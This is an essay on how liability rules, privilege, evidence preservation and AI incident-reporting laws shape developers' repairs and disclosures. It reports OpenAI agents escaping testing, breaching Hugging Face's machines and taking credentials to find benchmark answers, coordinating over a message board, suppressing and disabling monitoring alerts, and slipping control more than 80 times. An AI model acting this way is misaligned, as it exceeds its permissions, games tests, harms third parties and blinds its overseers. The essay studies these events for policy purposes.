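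OpenAI also did not publicly announce this fix for at least several weeks. Its silence fits the prediction that fearful companies make repairs quietly, but it is poor evidence of fear, because companies rarely announce repairs to their internal software and OpenAI did not yet know of any serious harm to an outsider. The repair came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the repair rule would not keep evidence of it from the jury in a suit over that attack.

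Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and obtained some of its credentials. They were mostly looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that on July 16 Hugging Face disclosed an attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's report says that an alert on July 19 led the company to investigate, and that on July 20 it told Hugging Face that OpenAI was connected to the attack.

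### Corrections at OpenAI's expense

OpenAI (2026) announced its first corrections on July 21, when it acknowledged its role. It said it was tightening controls on its research systems, even though this would slow its research. A week later, it said it had deactivated the unreleased model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes much more extensive changes. The company was isolating risky workloads more strictly from the internet and its other systems. It now required automated monitors to check its most capable models' chain of thought (their written reasoning) for signs of misbehavior whenever those models had access to tools during training or testing. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. OpenAI had also paused some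 training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

These fixes cost much more than a disclaimer. OpenAI describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research," and it made the changes well before California sued. The fixes are evidence against the idea that a developer facing possible liability will avoid expensive corrections. But they don't show that OpenAI would have withdrawn a profitable product, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for customers.

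OpenAI also published a statement that a defense lawyer worried about liability would have removed. The company wrote that if its current monitoring had been running at the time, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This would help OpenAI show that the monitoring is a remedial measure, but it is also nearly everything a plaintiff would want to prove about the old arrangements. A judge could admit the analysis as evidence even while excluding the monitoring itself.

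The company's wording does look cautious in one place. Its blog post says that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says they "could have." Only "should have" comes close to admitting carelessness. Lawyers may have chosen the milder wording for the report, but if so, they missed the stronger wording in the blog post.

OpenAI also limited what outsiders examined. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study risks from AI, to analyze only the part of the incident from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents collaborated through the message board. The assigned period begins on the day the evaluations resumed, so it leaves out the warning signs in May and June and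 the repair on July 5 and 6. OpenAI disclosed those events itself and said it was still reviewing how its staff had responded. It may simply have wanted a quick report on the attack, but the restriction kept independent researchers from examining the period most relevant to a negligence claim.

### How California used what OpenAI disclosed

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about the safety of its testing. According to Stanciuc (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state wants a court order requiring changes, OpenAI's profits from the conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

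In its opening paragraphs, the complaint does not argue that the new isolation and monitoring prove that the old setup was inadequate. The state hardly needs that argument, because OpenAI had already described the old setup's failings. Several of the main allegations closely follow the company's own account:

- OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while testing its models.
- It "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.
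- It discovered the attack days late.
- It has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it gave the attorney general's office.

The accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have heard about it from Hugging Face, whereas the technical report says OpenAI found suspicious activity itself and then contacted Hugging Face. Either way, the attack had been over for days by then, so the disagreement affects how bad OpenAI's monitoring looks more than whether it failed.

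On the day the technical report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. Less than three months later, California's complaint against OpenAI included a similar charge. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state also used two later disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

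The October disclosure is especially damaging because monitoring was central to the corrections OpenAI had announced in August. To get a court order requiring changes, California has to persuade the judge that the danger continues, and evidence that a fix is unreliable helps it do so. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that the complaint also mentions a pause in training that OpenAI announced on September 25 and ended on October 1. California could argue from the six-day pause that the company's caution did not last.

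In public, at least, OpenAI treats its safety fixes as a defense. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered the suit by pointing to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. When eight states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users, the company similarly said that it had built protections for children.

The complaint gives a developer more reason to worry about explaining a flaw than about correcting it. But the state also accuses OpenAI of explaining too little, saying the company answered its subpoenas (legal demands for information) with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. A developer that said less to protect itself would make that accusation easier to prove.

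One developer's disclosures can also add to the pressure on its competitors. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy organizations filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) days before California sued. The complaint names OpenAI along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. It opens with the Hugging Face attack, then lists incidents that journalists reported afterward. A company may therefore be sued even if it doesn't disclose its own flaws.

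### Other reasons to make the same fixes

These fixes followed injuries and, in two cases, lawsuits. The timing doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the fixes, because other people were demanding the same changes.

On September 5, 2025, ten days after the Raines sued, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI about the safety of children using ChatGPT. AP News' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025) reported that they had unusual power over the company because they regulate nonprofits such as OpenAI, and that they had spent months reviewing its plans. OpenAI therefore had good reason to satisfy them, regardless of how it expected a jury to rule. Later that month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by the company's actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*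 (2025). OpenAI released the parental controls the following week.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that fifteen states had demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. OpenAI published its technical report two days later. The subpoena did not prompt the report, since OpenAI had promised one in July, but the company knew that officials would read it.

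OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret by then, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it, reported it to law enforcement, and was reconstructing what the agents had done. Hugging Face also did not sound like a company preparing to sue. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If OpenAI thought a suit by Hugging Face was unlikely, the corrections are weaker evidence of how it would behave if it expected to be sued.

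The company also had business reasons. It said it was strengthening safeguards partly because of what its next model, Astra, would be able to do, so it might have made some of the changes even if there had been no attack. It also stressed in its reports that the incident did not affect customers' data, which business customers would want to know before renewing a contract.

Another problem with treating these cases as a test is that, by the arithmetic in the previous section, even a developer that fears juries should fix a flaw likely to injure many more people. ChatGPT's handling of suicidal users is that kind of flaw. The plaintiffs' summary in *Raine* cites an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. This is a guess at how many such people use the chatbot, and most of them presumably have no claim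 against OpenAI. But if one in a thousand did, there would be about 78 new claims a year. With 78 people already injured and the earlier assumptions about juries, a free fix breaks even when it prevents about 20 more injuries, so one that prevented a third of the next year's injuries would pay for itself.

So OpenAI would probably have improved the chatbot whether or not it feared that jurors would hear about the change. The same is true of agents that could break into other companies' computers again. These cases count against the claim that fear of liability generally stops developers from fixing serious flaws. They don't rule out that it stops some fixes, such as those for rare harms or for a model that is about to be retired.

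### Fixes that never happened

The three cases above are a poor sample because they became well known through deaths or a spectacular attack, and companies are most likely to act in those circumstances. A developer that decides against a fix doesn't announce that decision. The flaw may come to light only if it hurts someone else, that person finds a lawyer, and the lawyer obtains the company's internal documents. If the case settles early, the public may never learn why the company did nothing. Long delays happen in related industries. For example, Tesla recalled its Autopilot software more than four and a half years after the crash in *Benavides*, though nothing shows that the repair rule was the reason.

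Nobody appears to have published systematic data on how often AI developers fix the flaws people report to them, or how long they take. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm, but they do not routinely record when the developer learned of the flaw or whether and when it made a fix. In computer security, by contrast, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports what it finds to the maker and publishes how long the repairs take.

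Besides measuring the average delay in fixing flaws, a study of AI could compare the delays for flaws that had already injured someone with those for equally serious flaws that the developer had caught in testing. Only flaws in the first group have injured people who could use a fix as evidence against the developer, so if that evidence deters repairs, developers should fix those flaws more slowly. Publicity about an injury could lead developers to fix the flaw faster, so the researchers would have to concentrate on injuries that never reached the news. They would also need to record what each fix cost, including lost business, because a developer might delay a fix for fear of losing customers rather than fear of liability.

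Developers have the information for such a study. OpenAI evidently has some record of the more than 80 times it lost control of its agents. For each one, it could publish when an employee first noticed the problem, when the company fixed it, and whether the agents had harmed anyone outside the company. Those dates, even from one developer, would be better evidence about delay than three lawsuits.

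## Investigating an incident and keeping records of it

A record of when an employee first noticed each flaw would help researchers measure delay. It would also help plaintiffs prove how long the developer had known. The repair rule does not limit discovery, so it would not stop plaintiffs from getting the record, and it probably would not stop jurors from seeing it either.

A developer worried about liability can still fix the flaws it knows about, but may hesitate to look for others or to write down what it finds.

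### Why a developer might choose not to know

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to look for dangers. Because a company under strict liability must pay for all the harm it causes, it benefits from looking for a danger whenever the search costs less than it is likely to save.

Suppose a developer is strictly liable for harm caused by its chatbot, and there is a 10 percent chance that the chatbot has a flaw that will cause $40 million of harm. Fixing the flaw would cost $5 million, and a $1 million test would show for certain whether it exists. Without the test, the developer won't spend $5 million to prevent an expected loss of $4 million. With the test, it expects to spend $1.5 million, which is the cost of the test plus a 10 percent chance of paying for the fix. The test therefore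 saves the developer an expected $2.5 million.

Negligence can lead to a different result if courts judge a company only by what it knew. A developer that never ran the test would owe nothing, because it would have been reasonable not to spend $5 million to prevent an expected loss of $4 million. Running the test could then only cost the developer money. American courts try to avoid this by also asking what the company should have known. But jurors must then decide what a test nobody ran would have shown, which is much harder for a language model than for a pulley.

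The example so far leaves out people the flaw has already injured. If the test finds the flaw, they can demand the results and use them to prove a defect they might otherwise have struggled to prove. Suppose this would raise what the developer expects to pay them by $30 million. A 10 percent chance of paying that much has an expected cost of $3 million, which is more than the $2.5 million the test saves, so the developer is better off not testing, even under strict liability. Testing would save money only if the increase were less than $25 million.

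Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a similar problem in criminal law. A company that watches its employees more closely deters some crimes, but it also uncovers others that the government can punish it for. If the extra punishment costs more than the deterrence saves, the company will watch less closely.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) distinguish between measures that prevent wrongdoing and "policing measures", such as monitoring and investigating, which make punishment more likely. They find that strict liability is slightly better at getting companies to prevent wrongdoing, but that liability only for breaching a duty, such as a duty to monitor, is generally better at getting them to police it. They favor combining duties to monitor and report with some remaining strict liability.

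Their subject is deliberate misconduct by employees, such as price fixing, and a chatbot is not an employee, but the distinction is still useful here. A self-harm filter prevents injuries and usually gives earlier victims little new evidence. A search through old conversations may uncover unknown victims and the evidence they need. Fear of liability should therefore discourage the search more than the filter.

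### What lawyers do after a data breach

The best evidence on this comes from computer security. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, insurers, regulators, forensic investigators (who work out how an attacker got in) and others. The researchers didn't record the interviews because early discussions suggested that people would be uncomfortable or drop out. One researcher took notes instead, and the team later sent the interviewees a summary of the findings to check.

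After a breach, companies often put a lawyer in charge of the response, partly because the lawyer may be able to keep the investigators' work out of discovery. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups."

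Many of the lawyers blamed court rulings, especially a 2020 ruling in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report. One lawyer said that about 75 percent of cases produced a written report before that ruling and that no more than 25 percent do now.

When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it heavily. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs." Several lawyers wanted no written recommendations. One worried about a client that received nine recommendations, carried out three, and then suffered another breach that one of the other six would have prevented.

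Most of the investigators thought this made companies less secure in the long run. When employees leave, their successors have no written report to consult. Security staff can't show their managers an outside expert's written recommendation when they ask for money. One investigator asked how anyone could read out the 7,000 internet addresses that a client needed to block or allow. Written reports were also more likely when the company had behaved well, so the incidents that people could learn the most from were the least likely to be documented. Many lawyers replied that spoken advice was good enough, though several disagreed.

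Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches afterward. Investigators may overrate the value of their reports because they are paid to investigate. But the lawyers had little reason to exaggerate how often they discouraged reports, so that part of the evidence is convincing.

Most interview participants, however, thought that fear of legal discovery discouraged security testing before a breach more in theory than in practice, because preventing a breach mattered far more than the risk that a plaintiff would use the results. The lawyers did tone down the results. One received an assessment full of red warnings and asked the security firm to leave it as a draft. Companies therefore seem to keep looking for flaws but record less of what they find. This is still harmful, though less serious than the economic theory would allow.

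In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. The lack of a report could do more damage in AI, because an engineer retraining a chatbot needs the conversations in which it failed, possibly thousands of them, and can't work from a lawyer's spoken summary.

### The slides at Instagram

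It can be hard for a company to keep evidence of what it knew out of a trial. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court over its effects on minors. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the states could present evidence of what Meta knew but didn't say, even though they had not made a failure-to-warn claim (Daily Journal, *Meta loses bid to exclude internal evidence before August trial*, 2026).

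In July she refused to exclude Meta's internal studies of the risks of its platforms. She wrote that excluding everything Meta asked her to would "effectively disembowel the case," because the states had to prove that Meta's public statements were false and that Meta knew it. According to Daily Journal, she accepted that some examples might be unfairly prejudicial and of little value as proof, and let Meta submit a narrower request. An AI developer could likewise ask a court to exclude particular messages, but the court is unlikely to exclude the whole record of what the developer knew when the plaintiff has to prove that knowledge.

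MLex (2026) reported that on August 25 the jury saw an internal chat from July 2023. Company lawyers were removing data from slides that Instagram employees working on teenagers' safety were preparing for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The data showed that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the rate adults did, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the rate. The lawyers also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried about social media" to say that they "care deeply" about it. One employee guessed that the lawyers didn't want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify, and passed on an in-house lawyer's instruction that the slides should create "no litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri or another executive.

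Parts of the chat had been hidden as privileged. Gonzalez Rogers overruled a magistrate judge and released them during that day's testimony because she found that the lawyers had been giving business advice. Meta therefore had to explain both the figures and their removal.

Mosseri denied encouraging anyone to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, the director of product design who took part in the chat, said the team made sure that anything cut from the beginning of the slides appeared later. He also said the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram introduced in 2024. If he is right, the editing did not prevent the fix. The chat is better evidence that fear of litigation changes what executives learn than that it prevents fixes, though executives who learn less will probably approve fewer of them.

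Meta settled the next day. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reported that the deal covered claims by 47 states. A $17 billion settlement takes more than a day to negotiate, so the chat can't have been the only cause. But the states had already asked for a new review of all the documents that Meta called privileged, according to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*. More might have come out if the trial had continued.

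### A new switch with an old number

General Motors, for example, made a repair and left almost no record of it. In some of its small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version but did not give it a new part number.

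GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures seemed to stop with newer cars. Their records showed the same switch in old and new cars, so they had trouble explaining this. An expert working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in 2010 in a 2005 Cobalt, finally took several switches apart and found that their insides differed. The engineer testified that he knew of no such change, but a document with his signature later turned up. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and a compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

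The engineer may not have been thinking about juries. If he was, the repair rule would not have helped against the Meltons, because he approved the new switch four years before the crash. The missing number kept GM from diagnosing its own product while people went on driving cars with the old switch, and it did not keep the change secret.

Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM's board hired to investigate, also found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. Nobody could identify a lawyer who had told employees not to take notes.

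An AI developer can make the same mistake more easily, because it can retrain a model or rewrite the model's instructions without changing the name that users see. If the developer keeps no record of the change, its engineers may not be able to tell later which version gave a dangerous answer or whether the fix worked.

### Whether candor helps the plaintiff

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, apply this worry to AI companies' public warnings. Product liability depends heavily on whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the company knew of it. They conclude that candor is "good for safety but terrible for litigation," because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves. They expect company lawyers to push for less candor and call this the rational legal move.

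They also give the opposing argument, that a developer can tell jurors it spoke openly about dangers and worked hard to protect users. This will persuade jurors only if the developer did take precautions against the specific danger at issue. A chief executive who warned about chatbots and then released one without safeguards would have been in a better legal position by saying nothing.

The column treats candor in speeches and candor in internal tests alike, although they are very different. A speech about AI causing a catastrophe is weak evidence that a company knew its chatbot mishandled conversations about suicide, while an internal test in which the chatbot mishandled 40 of 100 such conversations is strong evidence. Toning down speeches would therefore give a developer very little legal protection, and suppressing tests would leave it unable to fix the flaw. VandeHei and Allen name no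 company whose lawyers have succeeded in either, and OpenAI published a long account of its failures after the Hugging Face attack.

### Choosing who investigates

After an incident, a developer first has to decide who will investigate. It can use its own engineers, an outside group that already knows its systems, or a new firm that its lawyer hires.

Lawyers who want to protect privilege often prefer to hire an investigation firm that has never worked for the client. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, many lawyers believe such a firm is easier to present as helping with legal advice. It also has no failures of its own to hide. But it has to learn the client's systems in the middle of an emergency. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in advice reprinted in Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response*, recommends hiring investigators through a three-party agreement that includes the lawyer, and drafting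 that agreement can delay the start of the investigation.

This delay would probably be longer for an AI company. In a full investigation of an agent, as Trout and colleagues describe it, investigators reconstruct the inputs, the outputs, the agent's use of software tools, and ideally its written reasoning. They then look for causes in the training data and the design, and check whether managers ignored warnings from earlier tests. Few outsiders can do all this, and a developer may not want to show its most valuable secrets to a firm it has just met.

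It is safer to run two inquiries. In one, engineers find the cause and fix it, keeping ordinary records that the company expects to hand over. In the other, a lawyer investigates what the company may owe and to whom. After a breach at the retailer Target, a federal court in 2015 protected the report of the team working for the lawyers from disclosure, because another team had investigated for business purposes. Most lawyers in the data breach study said such double investigations were uncommon, and they cost more than a single one. A small developer that can afford only one inquiry should choose the engineers', because without it the flaw will keep hurting people.

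### What privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Under *United States v. Kovel* (1961), it can also cover communications with an expert who helps the lawyer give that advice. A related protection, work product, covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit, though a judge can order a company to hand over factual material that the other side badly needs and can't get elsewhere.

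Neither protection covers the facts themselves, as the U.S. Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* in 1981. A company can refuse to reveal what an employee told its lawyer, but the employee must still answer questions about what happened. If an engineer finds that a chatbot's self-harm filter stops working after fifty messages, telling a lawyer doesn't make the finding secret. The lawyer's memo on whether the company was negligent, however, is probably privileged.

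The two kinds of writing should therefore go in separate documents. A single report that mixes test results with legal opinions can lead to a dispute over whether each paragraph is privileged, and a judge may release more of it than the company expected. Copying a lawyer on every engineering message is no better, because it may look like an attempt to hide ordinary business. Meta's experience suggests that a judge who finds one bad claim of privilege may start to doubt the others. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege when she approved the settlement.

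A company can also lose privilege by sharing a document too widely. Capital One already had a contract with its investigators before the breach, and it gave their report to dozens of employees, several regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even if nobody had sued. An AI developer faces an awkward choice because its engineers most need to read a diagnosis, but each additional reader makes the report look more like a business document. Showing it to an insurer or an outside evaluator can be even riskier.

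Privilege can also hurt a developer's defense, which lawyers who recommend it may not emphasize. A developer generally can't tell jurors that a thorough investigation cleared it and then refuse to let the plaintiff read the investigation. Records of precaution can help the defense only if the developer is willing to show them to the other side, so a company that keeps its entire response privileged may have no evidence it can use to prove that it was careful.

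### A privilege for self-criticism

Some defendants have asked courts to protect honest internal reviews from disclosure, whether or not a lawyer took part, under what is called the self-critical analysis privilege. The privilege dates from 1970, when a federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of its staff meetings in a malpractice suit over a patient's death. The court thought doctors would stop criticizing one another's work if plaintiffs could read what they said.

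The argument resembles the main reason for the repair rule and seems stronger, since a frank review is easier to skip than a repair. But courts have mostly been unwilling to extend the privilege to companies. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ordered a company to give an injured ship's worker the minutes of safety meetings held before the accident. The court reasoned that discovery would rarely stop companies from holding such meetings, because they have many other reasons to hold them, including avoiding lawsuits. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said much the same about security testing.

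*Dowling* concerned routine reviews before an accident and left open whether a review afterward might deserve protection. The data breach study suggests that fear of liability does the most harm to reviews done after an incident. But a developer in the California state courts can't claim this protection, because judges there may not create privileges that the legislature has not enacted. A state appeals court rejected this one for that reason in 1996. A developer should write every incident review assuming that a plaintiff will read it.

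Schwarcz and colleagues propose that legislatures protect the material companies produce while responding to a breach, whether or not a lawyer is involved, and in return require companies to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write freely, and plaintiffs would still learn what had happened. Separating what must be disclosed from what is protected would be harder for a language model, because a statement about why it gave a dangerous answer is often partly an opinion. The logs, model version and test results would be the obvious things to disclose.

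### Preserving the evidence

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. An email from a parent saying that a child died after talking to a chatbot would almost certainly be enough. The company should then suspend automatic deletion and tell the employees involved to keep their messages.

For an AI developer, the most important evidence may be the model itself. If the developer replaces it every few weeks, it should save a working copy of the version the injured person used, along with its instructions, filter settings and conversation logs. The saved copy also helps the defense, which may need to compare the old version with the fixed one before it can invoke the repair rule. Other evidence is outside the developer's control. Trout and colleagues note that a web page that misled an agent may have changed or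 disappeared by the time anyone investigates, so investigators should copy it at once.

The penalties for losing evidence depend mostly on intent. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to undo the harm if a company carelessly loses electronic records that it can't replace. If the company meant to deprive the other side of them, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable to the company, or enter judgment against it. A person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to twenty years.

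Google faced one of the lesser penalties in an antitrust suit by the game company Epic. It had let employees use chats that were automatically deleted after a day, even during the suit. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and Google lost. The actual messages might have been harmless.

Keeping every record conflicts with users' privacy, because chatbot logs contain users' secrets and many users want them deleted. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, for use in a copyright suit. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. A developer can reduce this conflict by preserving the conversations connected with a known incident before a court orders it to keep everyone's.

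### Writing down why a fix was chosen or rejected

Suppose engineers propose three responses to a chatbot's failures with suicidal users: a filter that ends the conversation, retraining, and an alert to a parent. The company chooses retraining. If its records contain only the proposal, a plaintiff can tell jurors that the company knew of two other safeguards and ignored them.

The lawyer who worried about nine recommendations feared this and responded by keeping them out of the report. A better remedy is to answer each recommendation in writing. The company might record that the filter wrongly ended 30 percent of harmless conversations about grief in a test, that two clinicians thought this would leave some people worse off, and that the team would try again when the error rate fell. If someone is hurt later, the company can use these notes to show that its choice was reasonable. They are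 also more believable than an explanation a witness first gives three years later.

Such a record helps only if the reasons are good and the company does what it promised. Notes showing that managers rejected the filter because it would reduce the time people spent chatting may support punitive damages. A promise to look at the filter again in March is harmful if nobody did. Even if the company writes nothing, which some lawyers would consider safer, its engineers will usually have discussed the filter in messages that the plaintiff can obtain, and the company will have no record of its decision to present alongside them. One lawyer in the data breach study thought that a judge who found no report or recommendations would see "a transparent effort to hide information from plaintiffs."

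The notes should be plain and factual. An engineer who writes that a model is "a disaster waiting to happen" may be trying to get a manager's attention, but may have to explain the phrase under oath if someone sues. "The model failed in 40 of 100 test conversations" is more useful to whoever has to fix the model, and gives a plaintiff less to quote. Lawyers can fairly ask engineers to reword their notes in this way, as long as the failure count stays in.

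## Reporting an incident to regulators, evaluators and the public

An injured person usually sees a company's internal notes only by suing and asking for them. But a company sends a report to a regulator within days, often before its engineers understand what went wrong. Because the report is the company's own statement, a plaintiff who obtains it can usually read it to a jury. So a developer that is willing to fix a flaw may still hesitate to report it.

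Legislators can reduce that fear by keeping reports out of lawsuits. Congress did this for railroads in 1910. Railroads have to report accidents to the government, but a person who sues over an accident can't use the report as evidence. California, New York and the European Union now have reporting laws for AI, but none seems to protect developers as much.

### What the AI laws require

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
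|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, including a death the model led to indirectly |
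| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Must the report describe the correction? | No | No | Yes |
| Who sees it | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it on | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
| Can a plaintiff get it? | Not as a public record; probably in discovery | Probably in discovery | Probably from the company, in an American suit |

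California's "critical safety incidents" are rarer than the name suggests. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or tampering with them, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophe, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
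- deception by a model, outside a test meant to provoke it, that gets around its developer's controls and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot probably isn't on this list, since nobody had lost control of the chatbot in the usual sense. The reporting duty therefore doesn't cover most of the flaws over which injured people are suing. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company seriously enough to meet the fourth description. The duty also doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable they are.

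Law firms have disagreed about which developers must report incidents within 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the duty as applying to "large" developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. ZwillGen reads it as covering all frontier developers, and the statute's wording supports that reading. The confusion may come from the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only large developers face.

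As Brookings explains, a developer has fifteen days to report an incident to California, or twenty-four hours if the public is in imminent danger. The fifteen days run from discovery, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include whether the developer did anything about the incident, even if a model escaped its control.

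The bill text published by Sidley exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so a plaintiff's lawyer can't get one from the state through a records request. But that act doesn't change discovery rights in lawsuits, and SB 53 creates no privilege for the report, so the plaintiff can ask the developer for its copy. The state can also share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Fisher Phillips notes that the public is due to get an anonymized summary each year from January 1, 2027. So few companies train models of this size that readers will often be able to guess which company a summary describes.

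New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour reporting deadline a marked difference from California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for the report, again without mentioning a correction. Davis Polk adds that the state may later accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead. Three days is often too short to find out why a language model did something, so the first report may well be wrong. A plaintiff who obtained it could compare it with the later, corrected account and suggest that the company had changed its story.

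The European law covers much more. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property, even if the model led to it only indirectly. The provider must report the incident and any "possible corrective measures". Under the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The provider sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports under the code should also include the root cause and what the provider has done in response.

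(A separate duty to report to national authorities covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of the high-risk rules, so a provider needs to check which ones already apply to it.)

Officials who receive a European report have to protect trade secrets and other confidential material in it. That duty doesn't bind the company, and an American judge can order it to hand over documents it sent abroad. In a federal case, the repair rule would probably cover the retraining but not the root cause. The European requirement is better for safety than the American ones, because an official who knows what the fix was can ask whether it worked. But it also makes the developer write down the information an American plaintiff would most want.

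### Laws that protect the report

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has the strongest protection for incident reports in recent American law. It will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, about a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Plaintiffs can't obtain the report, or drafts and other documents created solely to prepare it, in discovery or use them as evidence. Regulators generally can't punish a company using information they got only from its report, whereas California's attorney general can read an SB 53 report and then sue.

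The "sole purpose" condition leaves plaintiffs most of the evidence. They can still demand the logs, the engineers' messages, and the findings of any investigation the company needed for its own reasons. If Congress passed the same rule for AI, a developer could send the government a frank summary that plaintiffs could not use in court, but they could still obtain the diagnosis behind it, as they can now. It is hard to judge yet whether this protection makes companies more willing to report, because the duty to report begins only when CISA's detailed rules take effect, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them.

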